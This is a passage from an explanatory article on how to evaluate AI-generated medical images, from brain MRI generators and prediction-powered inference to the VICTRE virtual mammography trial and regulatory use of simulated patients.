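Jafrasteh and colleagues treat the second ranking as correct because the ADNI brains are real. That reasoning would not hold for every generator. ADNI participants are mostly older than those in UK Biobank, so a very good generator trained on UK Biobank should also score better than the ADNI brains on anatomy. But the result does count against this generator, because its anatomical errors were evidently larger than the difference between the two groups of real people.

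Remedios and colleagues used WASABI to compare their generators with the external patients. They expressed each result as a multiple of the distance between two random halves of the external set.

| Generator | FID from held-out scans | WASABI distance from external patients (random halves = 1) | Average ventricle volume compared with real | Spread of ventricle volumes (real = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
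| Latent rectified flow | 13.6 | 6.4 | −15% | 0.71 |
| Flow matching | 19.2 | 7.8 | +29% | 1.19 |
| Velocity prediction | 34.8 | 10.6 | +31% | 1.07 |
| Clean prediction | 54.9 | 11.3 | +29% | 1.03 |
| Rectified flow | 13.6 | 18.5 | −22% | 0.73 |

The generators differ mainly in what the network learns to predict while removing noise, though the latent one also works on compressed scans. The table leaves out a sixth generator, which failed to train properly. Rectified flow tied for the best FID, and readers judged its images real more often than any other generator's, but the anatomy in its images was the furthest from that of the external patients.

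The multiple of 6.4 is hard to judge because the two halves used as a baseline came from the same two studies. In the UK Biobank experiment, real scans of healthy ADNI participants were about 24 times as far from real UK Biobank scans as two halves of UK Biobank were from each other. A perfect copy of the MedForj training data would therefore probably have exceeded the baseline too. The WASABI distance between the training scans and the external patients' scans would show by how much, but the researchers don't report it.

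The ventricle columns come from a separate comparison of six brain regions, which used all 8,016 test scans. Only 1,339 of those were external, so most came from the same studies as the training set. Flow matching did best. In repeated draws of 1,000 real scans, a statistical test detected no difference between its volumes and real ones in about 85% of draws for the thalamus and putamen and 91% for the cerebellar cortex. For the cerebral cortex and the ventricles, the test detected a difference in more than 90% of draws for every generator.

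The latent generator had the best WASABI score but produced too little variety. The standard deviation of ventricle volume in its images was only 71% of that in real images. If the volumes followed a bell curve and the average were right, brains more than two real standard deviations from the average would make up 0.5% of its images instead of 4.6%. Researchers would particularly want to include these brains because enlarged ventricles often accompany dementia.

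Comparing averages alone would miss this problem. Many studies of synthetic brains use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. *Metadata-conditioned generative models to synthesize anatomically-plausible 3D brain MRIs* calls more than half of its synthetic brain regions plausible because their differences from real ones were small compared with the effects of age and sex. In *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025), 62.8% of cortical regions matched well and only one had a d above 0.5. MedForj's rectified flow model had an absolute d of 0.06 or less in five of its six regions, but the spread in those five regions was 19% to 24% too narrow.

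Synthetic images can also have the correct averages and spreads but the wrong relations between variables. For example, a generator could swap the ventricles of young and old people without changing the overall distribution. Researchers can check for this by measuring how volumes change with age and differ by sex. *Diffusion-Based Synthesis of 3D T1w MPRAGE Images from Multi-Echo GRE* (2025) did so for a model that translates one kind of brain MRI into another. Brain regions shrank with age in the synthetic scans much as they did in the acquired ones, and the general pattern of sex differences was also right. However, each synthetic scan started from a real scan of the same person, so the relation with age may have come from the input, whereas a generator that starts from noise has to learn it.

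### Finding where images differ

Volumes give no information about errors inside a region. Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting AI-Generated Biomedical Images with Confidence through Advanced Statistical Inference*, developed a test that locates such errors on the surface of the brain. The test treats each image as a continuous function, with a value at every point s, and estimates the difference between the two averages:

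difference(s) = average synthetic value at s − average real value at s

It then draws a confidence band around this difference. Where the band excludes zero, the synthetic average is significantly too high or too low.

The confidence band has to account for the number of points. Testing 10,000 points separately at the 5% level would flag about 500 of them even if the real and synthetic images came from the same source. Gu and colleagues construct simultaneous confidence regions, which contain the true difference at every point at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They construct similar regions for the covariance.

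They applied the test to brain images from the Human Connectome Project and found significant differences. The scans recorded brain activity while people tapped their fingers, according to William & Mary, where one of the statisticians teaches. The team trained a diffusion model on these scans, and the model's images showed activity in areas that should not have been active.

Gu and colleagues also corrected the images with a transformation that aligns their mean and covariance with the real ones. With one feature, such a transformation is

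x′ = μᵣ + (σᵣ / σₛ) × (x − μₛ)

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and r and s stand for real and synthetic. It shifts the synthetic values to the real mean and stretches them to the real spread.

This transformation can remove a systematic error but can't restore a missing group. In the earlier example, the model omits a subtype that affects 5% of patients and whose values lie 3 units from the rest. The transformation moves the model's mean from 0 to 0.15 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.195, which reduces the Fréchet distance from 0.06 to zero. The subtype is still missing, because the images' values still form a single bell curve, now slightly wider. The comparison was also with the original data, so the result shows how well the model reproduced its source. Researchers could run the same test against an external cohort to check a claim about other patients.

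### Searching for a counterpart

Researchers can check whether a kind of finding occurs in patients by searching an archive for a real scan that shows it. MedForj includes a limited search of this type, in which Remedios and colleagues displayed synthetic brains next to their two nearest neighbours in the training set. They concluded that the generators had not memorised the training set. They measured nearness by the average squared difference between voxels (3D pixels). But they had randomly rotated the scans by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to 5 mm during training, so the search could easily miss a copy. It would also miss a patient with the same anatomy whose head lay at a different angle.

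A search for real patients who match a synthetic image needs a rule for what counts as a match, based on the finding. For synthetic chest CTs that each show an unusual lung nodule, the rule might require a real nodule in the same lobe, with the same type of border and a diameter within 2 mm. Researchers can choose that tolerance by scanning the same patient twice and measuring how much the diameter readings vary, because a stricter rule would sometimes reject the patient's own second scan. The archive they search should exclude the generator's training data, since a match there might be the scan that the generator copied. Radiologists should also judge the possible matches without knowing which nodules are synthetic.

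The number of matches is hard to interpret without a baseline, because many real patients would have no match in a small archive either. The researchers should therefore run the same search for real patients from a third source. Suppose 80% of these patients have a match, but only 60% of the synthetic images do. If plausible synthetic images match as often as real ones and implausible ones never match, then 0.60/0.80, or 75%, of the synthetic images are plausible.

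Invented images may sometimes match by chance. To measure how often, the researchers could add images altered to show something impossible. If 20% of these match, the estimate becomes (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or about 67%. A generator that produces common findings too often would also get more matches, because those findings are easier to find in any archive. The researchers should therefore compare match rates separately for each kind of finding.

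A counterpart search could confirm a discovery, such as a combination of abnormalities that a generator produced before doctors had described it. For the result to be convincing, researchers would need to fix the matching rule beforehand and report every search, including failed ones. If they tested 1,000 odd-looking images with a rule that produces chance matches 1% of the time, they would expect about ten matches even if none of the images showed a real condition. MedForj is unlikely to produce such a discovery about brain lesions, because its developers removed scans with large lesions or other gross focal disease from the training data.

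### Checking a scan against the same patient

The natural comparison for a translated image or a prediction of a patient's future is that patient's real scan. The same approach works for virtual staining, in which a model predicts how a slice of tissue would look after chemical staining, because a laboratory can stain the slice afterwards.

Remedios and colleagues tested their generators on 100 external patients, 50 from each study. They took each patient's real scan, damaged it in five ways by computer, and used the generators to restore it. They then compared the result with the original scan using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is

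PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(brightness range / typical error)

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between voxels. The errors below are approximate values for flow matching, the best generator overall, converted back from PSNR.

| Damage | Error in the damaged scan (% of brightness range) | Error after restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Thick slices with gaps | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Noise | 11.3 | 5.5 |
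| Missing scanner data | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| Head movement | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Central block removed | 4.6 | 2.3 |

The first four kinds of damage leave information about the whole brain, which limits what the generator can invent. Only in the last does it have to make up part of the patient's anatomy, and the low error there is misleading because the removed block was just 4.8% of the volume. The researchers note that the untouched surroundings dominate the score. If all the remaining error was inside the block, the typical error there was about 11%. Scans with an empty block even scored higher on a second measure, structural similarity (0.945), than those that rectified flow had filled in (0.869).

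A generator can produce images that resemble a group of patients overall but still restore individual patients' scans poorly. The latent generator's anatomy was closest to the external patients overall, but it was the worst of the five working generators at restoring their scans, with an average PSNR of 22.9 dB compared with 28.8 dB for flow matching. Part of the cause is the autoencoder, because compressing and expanding an undamaged scan reduced its PSNR to 26.7 dB before the diffusion process had added any error. The latent generator also needed a different restoration method, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

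Remedios and colleagues argue, but didn't directly test, that a generator trained without lesions won't erase a real lesion if the restoration has to agree with the damaged scan. The argument can't apply to a lesion inside the missing block, because the remaining scan would contain no sign of it.

A good average can also conceal a bad result for one patient. In *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images*, three AI methods predicted contrast-enhanced scans of people with brain tumours. For one patient with a high-grade tumour, all three predictions agreed well with the real scan. For another, the predictions differed clearly from the real scan and from each other. Even for a single patient, a good pixel score isn't enough. *Anatomically Guided Latent Diffusion for Brain MRI Progression Modeling* (2026) points out that a scan can have a high PSNR,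 which is one such score, and still have implausible brain volumes.

Predicted follow-up brain scans need an additional baseline, a copy of the patient's first scan, because the brain changes slowly and the copy already closely matches the second scan. Suppose a patient's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, shrinks from 3.50 ml to 3.36 ml in two years. A model that predicts no change is wrong by only 4%, but it misses the entire decline. A model that predicts 3.43 ml is wrong by 2% and still misses half of it. Researchers should therefore report how much of the change a model predicted, as well as how closely its predicted scan matches the real one.

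*Synthesizing Individualized Aging Brains in Health and Disease with Generative Models* (2025) compares predicted and actual follow-up scans from ADNI, a dataset the model was not trained on. It reports errors as a percentage of total brain volume, so an error of 0.05% would be trivial for the whole cortex but a tenth of the volume of a structure that makes up 0.5% of the brain. No variant of the method was best in every region for people with Alzheimer's disease, which the paper attributes to how much the disease varies between patients.

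The test included only eight healthy people and eight with Alzheimer's. With eight patients, the 95% margin around an average error is about 0.84 times the standard deviation of the errors, so the test could detect only large differences between methods.

### Correcting a synthetic estimate with real patients

Researchers can also use paired scans to correct a conclusion drawn from synthetic images. The method is called prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap predictions with a small number of cases for which both the prediction and the true value are available. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for estimating an average, θ:

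θ̂ = (λ/U) Σ g(Wⱼ) + (1/L) Σ (Zⱼ − λ g(Wⱼ))

Here Wⱼ is the information available for everyone, g(Wⱼ) is the prediction made from it, and Zⱼ is the true value. The first sum runs over the U cases with only a prediction, and the second over the L cases with both a prediction and a true value. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get. The second sum corrects for bias in the predictions. *Generation-Powered Inference for Distribution-Valued Outcomes* (2026) calls this correction the rectifier and extends the approach to cases where each outcome is a whole distribution instead of one number.

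Suppose a hospital wants to know the average volume of one type of tumour among 2,000 patients. All of them have an MRI without contrast, and a model predicts what a contrast scan would show. The hospital chooses 100 patients at random and gives them a real contrast scan.

1. In the 1,900 patients with only a synthetic contrast scan, the average tumour volume is 14.0 ml.
2. In the other 100, the synthetic scans average 13.6 ml and the real ones 12.1 ml, so the synthetic scans are 1.5 ml too high on average.
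3. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 14.0 − 1.5, or 12.5 ml.

If real and synthetic volumes each have a standard deviation of 8 ml, and the difference between a patient's real and synthetic volumes has a standard deviation of 3 ml, the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(3²/100 + 8²/1,900), or about 0.35 ml.

| Scans used | Estimated average (ml) | 95% margin (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 synthetic | 14.0 | ±0.4 |
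| 100 real | 12.1 | ±1.6 |
| Both, with correction | 12.5 | ±0.7 |

The synthetic scans alone give the narrowest margin of error, but that margin does not include their bias, and more synthetic scans would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. The corrected estimate is less than half as uncertain as the one from the real scans alone. Without synthetic scans, the hospital would need about 520 real contrast scans to get the same precision.

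The reduction in real scans depends on how well the synthetic scans predict individual patients. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the required number of real cases falls by about R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. In this example, R² is about 0.86, and the hospital needs 81% fewer real scans. The reduction is slightly smaller than R² because the 1,900 synthetic scans also leave some uncertainty.

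If the synthetic volumes were unrelated to the real ones, setting λ to 1 would give a standard error of about 1.15 ml, compared with 0.8 ml from the 100 real scans alone. Setting λ to 0 would ignore the synthetic scans. Statisticians choose λ from the data, and a suitable choice makes the estimate at least as precise as one from real cases alone.

### Synthetic images without a patient

The correction needs pairs, and most generated images aren't paired with real ones. Suppose the hospital instead has 100,000 scans from a generator that starts from noise, with an average tumour volume of 14.0 ml. The 100 real patients average 12.1 ml, so the synthetic average is 1.9 ml too high. Subtracting 1.9 from 14.0 gives 12.1, which is the real patients' average again, so the synthetic images add nothing to the estimate.

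Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) address this problem for text in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*. They generate each synthetic text from an individual real one, so its errors can be informative about that real text. Their method then combines the real and synthetic data, giving the synthetic data more weight the better they predict the real data. If the two are independent, the synthetic data don't improve the estimate, though with enough real data they don't harm it either. The medical equivalent would be to generate each synthetic scan from one patient's scan or tumour outline. But Byun and colleagues tested the method on language data, and the gains may not be as large for scans.

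Other methods use unpaired synthetic images but offer a different guarantee. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (Bashari, Lotan and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers, such as diagnoses, that includes the right one at a chosen rate. Setting the size of these sets normally requires real cases with known answers. With fewer than nine such cases, the standard method can guarantee a 90% rate only by listing every possible diagnosis.

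Bashari and colleagues use synthetic cases to make the sets smaller. Each case has a score for how unusual it looks, and their method maps the scores of real cases onto those of synthetic cases. The guarantee holds for any synthetic data, but the sets become much smaller only if the two kinds of score are well aligned. They obtained smaller sets in an image classification experiment that used a diffusion model to generate the synthetic data. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other problems, including hypothesis tests. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* describes its protection against poor synthetic data as a guardrail.

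### Which patients the guarantee covers

The guarantee for a corrected average covers the patients from whom the hospital drew its random sample. Suppose the synthetic scans overstate tumour volume by 1.5 ml at this hospital but by 3 ml at another, where the scanner is older. If the second hospital used the first hospital's correction, its average would still be 1.5 ml too high, and the margin of ±0.7 ml would exclude the true value. The second hospital has to measure the bias in some of its own patients.

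The sample must also be random, or the researchers must know each patient's chance of selection. If doctors order contrast scans only for patients who look seriously ill, the correction describes the bias only in those patients. Researchers can deliberately choose some patients more often, as long as they weight the results to compensate. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) tested this on chest X-rays for enlarged hearts. Using the model's predictions with randomly selected patients gave narrower margins of error than ignoring the predictions. Selecting patients whose predictions were uncertain narrowed the margins further, and a selection rule designed to minimise the final uncertainty narrowed them most.

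The 100 patients must also be new to the model. If their contrast scans were in its training set, it may reproduce them almost exactly, which would make the measured bias far smaller than the bias in other patients. Repeated scans of one person are also not independent, so a researcher who counted every scan as a separate patient would get a margin of error that was too narrow. The Australian study used for MedForj, for example, contains 1,203 scans of 673 people. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* leaves such grouped data to future work.

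Finally, a correct average can hide errors in a subgroup. In the hospital example, a subtype that affects 5% of patients would contribute about five people to the sample of 100. If the synthetic scans show the subtype's tumours at half their real size, the corrected average for all patients accounts for this error, but five cases are too few to reliably correct the subtype's own average. The power formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 real cases, and a random sample would need about 400 patients to include 20 with the subtype. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists estimating disease prevalence as a use of the method, with medical imaging as one source of predictions. For a rare disease, however, finding enough real patients to measure the bias may be the most expensive part of the study.

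## Comparing trials on synthetic patients with trials on people

A company that wants to sell a new scanner has to show that the scanner finds disease at least as well as the old one, but may not care whether each synthetic patient has a real counterpart. Some researchers therefore judge synthetic patients by their adequacy for a purpose, in this case a decision about a device. They run an in silico trial, which tests the device on simulated patients, and consider the patients good enough if the trial reaches the same conclusion as a trial on people. In Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026), the statistician Yulia Gel describes this kind of agreement as the goal for clinical trials that use synthetic data.

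### The VICTRE trial

The founding example is VICTRE, the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018), FDA researchers Badano, Graff and colleagues used it to replicate a human trial of a Siemens breast scanner. Both trials tested whether the scanner's digital breast tomosynthesis mode could replace its digital mammography mode. Mammography takes a flat X-ray in which tissue at different depths overlaps. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from different angles, which software turns into a stack of thin slices.

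The simulation had four parts.

1. **Breasts.** A program placed fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments at random inside a breast-shaped volume. Engineering software then calculated how the breast would deform under compression. There were four density types, from fatty breasts 6 cm thick when compressed to extremely dense ones 3.5 cm thick.
2. **Lesions.** In 1,944 of the virtual women, the team inserted masses with spiky borders, clusters of calcifications, or both. Each mass was about 5 mm across and 2% denser than glandular tissue. Each cluster had five specks just under 0.2 mm wide.
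3. **X-rays.** Another program followed simulated X-rays through the breast and into a model of the Siemens detector, using known physics and the device's published specifications. For tomosynthesis it produced 25 images across a 50-degree arc.
4. **Readers.** Thirty computational readers judged small regions cut from the images.

The readers were all versions of one algorithm, a channelised Hotelling observer. Five filters, matched to the size of the lesion, turn each region into a list of five numbers, v. The reader then calculates a score:

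t = (v̄₁ − v̄₀)ᵀ K⁻¹ v

Here v̄₁ and v̄₀ are the average lists for training regions with and without a lesion, and K is the covariance matrix of the filter outputs. A higher score means a lesion is more likely. The formula gives most weight to filters that respond differently to lesions and normal tissue, and less to filters whose output varies a lot regardless. The thirty readers differed only because each was trained on its own random sample of 100 pairs of regions.

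VICTRE had 2,986 virtual patients after computing failures removed 14. The human trial had 326 women, 104 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. Each woman had both kinds of imaging, and 31 radiologists read the results. The human trial took about four years. VICTRE took 1.75 years, including two weeks for the main computation, and the team estimates that it used a third of the resources of the human trial.

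| Lesions | Human trial: AUC, mammography → tomosynthesis | Gain (standard error) | VICTRE: AUC, mammography → tomosynthesis | Gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.818 → 0.861 | +0.043 (0.017) | 0.901 → 0.960 | +0.059 (0.006) |
| Masses | 0.858 → 0.923 | +0.065 (0.017) | 0.830 → 0.921 | +0.090 (0.008) |
| Calcifications | 0.796 → 0.749 | −0.047 (0.032) | 0.971 → 0.998 | +0.027 (0.004) |

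Both trials favoured tomosynthesis overall, and the two gains differ by less than one standard error. Badano and colleagues conclude that the FDA would probably have made a similar decision about this scanner from the simulated data.

The comparison was not very demanding, though, because the human result is so uncertain that any simulated gain between about 0.01 and 0.08 would have been statistically compatible with it. VICTRE's overall figure also depends on its mix of lesions. It had about as many clusters as masses, whereas the radiologists in the human trial reported 85 masses and 29 calcified lesions. In those proportions, the simulated gain would be about 0.074, which is still compatible with the human result but further from it.

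### The disagreement about calcifications

For calcifications, tomosynthesis did better in the trial on synthetic patients and worse in the trial on people. The human trial's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.02, so that trial alone doesn't show that tomosynthesis is worse. But the two trials' results differ by 2.3 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the true effects were the same. Because this is one of several subgroup comparisons, the evidence that the trials disagree is only suggestive.

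Badano's team describes the results as consistent because, in both trials, tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications. The team also writes that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly outperforms" mammography for calcifications, a conclusion that relies on the simulation where it disagrees with the human trial. That is hard to reconcile with judging a simulation by whether its conclusions match those of human trials, since by that standard the disagreement has to count against the simulation.

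The team offers reasons for the difference. Simulated patients don't move, so tiny specks may look sharper than they would in a real scan. The human trial counted any lesion with a calcified part as calcified, and it used two views of each breast instead of one. VICTRE's readers also had an easier task. *In silico imaging clinical trials* explains that they knew the lesion's shape and location in advance, whereas a radiologist has to search the whole breast. These explanations fit the higher AUC for clusters on simulated mammograms, which was 0.971, compared with 0.796 for calcifications in people. The simulated clusters were so easy to detect on mammograms that tomosynthesis could not have raised the AUC by more than 0.029.

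### How much one matching trial proves

A simulation with no connection to reality would still show the new device to be better about half the time, and with thousands of virtual patients, almost any difference would be statistically significant. It is therefore weak evidence if a simulated trial and a human trial agree once on which device is better. Agreement in five trials out of five would be much stronger evidence, since a worthless simulation would match all five only once in 32 attempts. The five should include trials in which the new device turned out to be no better, because otherwise a simulation that always gives better results for the sharper image could match them all.

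The error on past trials can also serve as a margin for the next one, as with the exchangeable research questions discussed earlier. With a single past trial, that margin is guaranteed to cover the next error only half the time, and even that assumes there is no reason to expect a different error for the new device.

Tuning a simulation could also make its results match those of a human trial. VICTRE's developers adjusted the lesions until readers did about as well on simulated mammograms as published studies had reported for real ones. They avoided looking at tomosynthesis results while doing so, and they fixed all the models before the pilot stage. They therefore did not tune the gain from tomosynthesis, but the simulation was not a forecast, because the human trial had already finished.

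A simulation for a new device should arguably be calibrated on the old device, for which human results exist, and then used to predict results for the new one. But the prediction depends heavily on the calibration. For masses, tomosynthesis added 0.024 to mammography's AUC of 0.972 in fatty breasts and 0.124 to its AUC of 0.679 in extremely dense breasts. Making the simulated lesions slightly easier or harder to see could therefore change the predicted benefit considerably.

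A match for one scanner is also weak evidence of a match for another. Badano and colleagues warn that their findings don't transfer directly to other mammography and tomosynthesis systems. The virtual patients didn't cover the range of disease in the human trial either. The simulation used one design of mass and one of cluster, and it left out architectural distortions and asymmetries, which together made up 15% of the human lesions. The simulated masses were all about 5 mm, while only 29 of the 134 lesions in people were smaller than 10 mm.

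A larger human trial, comparing the same two technologies in more than 100,000 patients, was under way when *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* appeared. If its researchers report detection separately for masses and calcifications, the results could show whether VICTRE or the smaller human trial was right about calcifications.

### Simulated test cases for diagnostic AI

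Researchers have also used VICTRE's software to test diagnostic AI. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) released M-SYNTH, a collection of simulated mammograms with four breast densities and several levels of X-ray exposure. Hospitals can't easily supply such a collection, because it would be unethical to X-ray the same woman repeatedly at different doses just to test a program.

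In M-SYNTH, an AI model did worse in denser breasts and better when the mass itself was denser. Radiologists would expect both results, so they are a useful check but teach us little. More surprisingly, the model did best at exposures below the recommended dose for the type of breast. If this holds for patients, women could have mammograms with less radiation. But the result might come only from the simulated noise or from how the model was trained, and, as is often true of the conclusions that would be most valuable, there is no human trial to compare it with.

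*T-SYNTH* (2025) extends the approach to tomosynthesis. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, it covers four breast densities, masses with a radius of 5, 7 or 9 mm, and three mass densities, ranging from that of glandular tissue to 10% higher. A developer can change one factor at a time across the 36 possible combinations. If a program misses small masses only in dense breasts, the developer can see whether mass size or breast density contributes more to the misses.

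The catalogue lists two uses for T-SYNTH, developing AI programs and testing them comparatively. The images don't have to be as realistic for comparing programs as for measuring a program's accuracy. Suppose program A finds 85% of masses in patients and program B finds 80%. If the simulated masses are too easy to find, A might find 95% of them and B 90%. Both rates would be too high, but the ranking and the difference would be right. The ranking could still be wrong if one program relied on a feature that only simulated masses have.

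### Virtual trials with a learned generator

Physics-based simulation requires someone to design the anatomy. In *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead used a generative model that learns the anatomy from scans. They trained a latent diffusion model using a dataset of 798 full-body CT scans from an archive of deceased people in New Mexico. A user enters a person's sex and ranges for age, height and weight, and the model generates a scan together with an outline of the organs. The method is meant to let a hospital enter the characteristics of its own patients and test an AI program on a matching synthetic group before using it.

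To test this, the team deliberately built two flawed programs. One estimated the percentage of body fat from two slices of a scan. It learned from 200 real scans chosen so that bigger bodies usually had a higher percentage of fat (a correlation of 0.87), so it could judge fat partly by size. The other estimated the percentage of muscle and had a similar flaw. The team tested both programs on 75 real people who followed the pattern in the training scans and 75 who did not, then repeated the tests on synthetic people matched to the real ones by sex, age, height and weight.

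| Program and group | Real people | Synthetic people | Synthetic people after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat, same pattern | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| Fat, different pattern | 3.66 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Muscle, same pattern | 1.43 | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| Muscle, different pattern | 5.54 | 4.34 | 5.10 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. Killeen and colleagues treat an error below about 2 as acceptable and one above 3 as serious, so the synthetic groups led to the right verdict all four times. A common statistical alternative uses the errors on familiar patients, giving more weight to patients who resemble the new group. For the groups with a different pattern, it predicted errors of only 1.31 for fat and 1.65 for muscle, so it would have wrongly passed both programs.

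The synthetic groups also helped show why the fat program failed. When the team used eight patient characteristics to predict the program's errors, muscle percentage was by far the most informative for both real and synthetic patients.

The last column of the table is a less realistic test than the middle one. Two people of the same sex, age, height and weight can have different amounts of fat, so the synthetic groups did not fully reproduce the patterns in the real ones. The team therefore discarded synthetic people who did not fit those patterns, a step they call re-biasing. A hospital that knew only its patients' sex, age, height and weight could not do this. It would have to rely on the estimate in the middle column, which understates the muscle program's error by 1.2 points.

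Even after selection, the match is less certain than the team suggests. They interpret p-values above 0.3 as a high probability that the real and synthetic errors come from the same distribution, but a p-value does not measure that probability. It can be high because the sample was too small to detect a difference. For muscle in the group with a different pattern, the confidence intervals imply that the synthetic people could understate the true error by as much as 1.2 points or overstate it by 0.3. To show that the two agree, researchers would need to choose an acceptable difference in advance, such as half a point, and test whether the true difference is smaller, a test this result would fail.

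The team also compared organ volumes and presented the results as evidence that synthetic organs have realistic sizes. The correlation averaged 0.911 across 16 structures, with values of 0.998 for the brain, 0.985 for the liver, 0.818 for the aorta and 0.692 for the prostate. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error in size. If every synthetic liver were 20% too large, the correlation could still be 1.

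It is also unclear what the correlations compare. A correlation requires paired measurements, and people matched only on sex, age, height and weight would not have brain volumes that agree almost perfectly. The correlations probably compare two outlines of the same synthetic scan, one from the generator and one from a separate segmentation program, since they appear beside a measure of how much those outlines overlap. If so, they show that the generator's scans and outlines are consistent with each other, but not that the organs are the right size. A better way to check size would be to measure the distance between the real and synthetic distributions of volumes, as WASABI does for the brain.

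The experiment was also a fairly easy test, because both groups of real people came from the same archive as the generator's training scans, and the team had planted the flaw that the virtual trial was meant to find. Killeen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the generator has learned from people similar to the target population. A virtual trial is therefore least likely to give a reliable warning to a hospital whose patients differ from everyone in the archive, even though such a hospital needs the warning most.

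### Which assumptions can be checked

The designers of a physics-based simulation have to write down each assumption, so other people can check and change it. Badano's team found that the simulated radiation dose was within 15% of the dose in the human trial. They also published their code. To test whether patient movement explains the disagreement about calcifications, a researcher can add movement to the simulation, change nothing else, and see whether the advantage of tomosynthesis disappears.

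A learned generator has no separate setting for movement or for most other things. Killeen's synthetic scans often had distorted arm bones, apparently because the bodies in the archive did not all lie with the same arm on top. Correcting this would require more scans and retraining, which might change something else. When the team entered the characteristics of a man whose right leg had been amputated, the synthetic scan had both legs. Nobody had decided to leave amputations out, but the input did not indicate the missing leg, so the generator produced a more typical body.

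Researchers can still check a generator's output. Killeen's team found that 98 of 100 synthetic scans had the anatomy of the requested sex, and that measured heights and weights were close to those in real scans. Deshpande and colleagues compared breast areas in their two sets of synthetic mammograms with those of the patients each set was based on, and neither distribution quite matched. VICTRE's designers set breast size directly. An error in a property that nobody measures can still affect a virtual trial unnoticed.

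This doesn't make physics-based simulation more accurate in every case. Its assumptions are written down, but they can still be wrong or be guesses. For example, Siemens keeps its image reconstruction software secret, so VICTRE's developers used a different method and chose a smoothing filter that looked reasonable. The simulated bodies are also simpler than real ones. Killeen and colleagues argue that existing digital bodies don't yet offer enough realism and variety to represent diverse populations at a reasonable cost. A generator can pick up variation that no designer has described, such as the different ways fat is distributed in people of the same weight. Simulation seems safer for questions about a scanner's physics, but a generator may be better for testing how an AI program copes with varied bodies, if the generator's training scans include such bodies.

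### Testing the images before a trial

In silico trials would have little use if a human trial had to confirm each one, so researchers want to know beforehand whether they can trust a set of images. In November 2026, Gel and colleagues at four American universities published a test for this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Healthcare in Europe reports that it combines statistics with computational topology, which uses computers to study how shapes are connected. The team tried the method on mammograms, comparing synthetic images with patient data at different radiation doses.

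Topology can turn the shape of an image into numbers. A standard method is to keep only the pixels above a brightness threshold, count the separate pieces and the holes, and repeat the count at other thresholds. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds usually belong to the structure of the image, while those that vanish quickly are often noise. If a thin ligament forms a closed loop and a generator breaks it at a single pixel, the average brightness hardly changes, but the count of holes drops by one. Broken ligaments were among the most common faults in the generators trained on breast phantoms, and FID was poor at detecting such faults, so topological measurements could help find them.

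The announcement describes the method's purpose but gives no error rates. Its value for approving devices will depend on which hypothesis researchers start from. If they assume that the real and synthetic images are the same, a small study will usually fail to show a difference, and poor images will pass. A manufacturer would then have reason to test as few images as possible. If they assume that the images differ by more than an agreed amount, the manufacturer has to collect enough evidence to rule that out.

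Even a well-designed test of synthetic images does not establish whether a trial using them would reach the same conclusion as a trial on people. Badano and colleagues say that VICTRE's virtual patients differed from real trial participants in many ways, yet the overall conclusion matched. Trials can also disagree when the images are realistic enough for most purposes. The gain from tomosynthesis in the human trial was only 0.043, and simulated calcifications that are slightly too sharp could create or remove a gain of that size.

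### How the FDA could use simulated trials

The FDA has not treated simulated patients as a complete substitute for people. By the time of VICTRE, it had issued guidance on how companies should report computer modelling in device applications. Badano's team wrote that in silico trials should complement and reduce human trials. Healthcare in Europe reports that the agency is now exploring how AI-generated data could shorten device trials from years to months. Gel's team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the team's test for use before and after a device reaches the market.

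One way to combine the two kinds of trial is to treat the simulated result as prior information, which researchers have already done in trials of medical implants. The prior has to be much less certain than the simulation's own standard error, to allow for the ways in which virtual patients differ from real ones. Suppose regulators accept VICTRE's gain of 0.059 but give it a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.006. Weighting each result by the inverse of its squared standard error gives

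combined gain = (0.043/0.017² + 0.059/0.03²) / (1/0.017² + 1/0.03²) ≈ 0.047

with a standard error of about 0.015. To match the precision of the original human trial, a new one would need only about 220 women instead of 326, if precision grows in proportion to the number of women.

For calcifications, the human trial found a loss of 0.047 and VICTRE a gain of 0.027. Combining them in the same way, with the same allowance for error, gives an estimated loss of less than 0.01, so the simulation would have hidden most of a possible harm that the human trial had detected. Regulators could guard against this by agreeing beforehand to ignore the simulated result for any type of lesion where it clearly differs from the result in patients.
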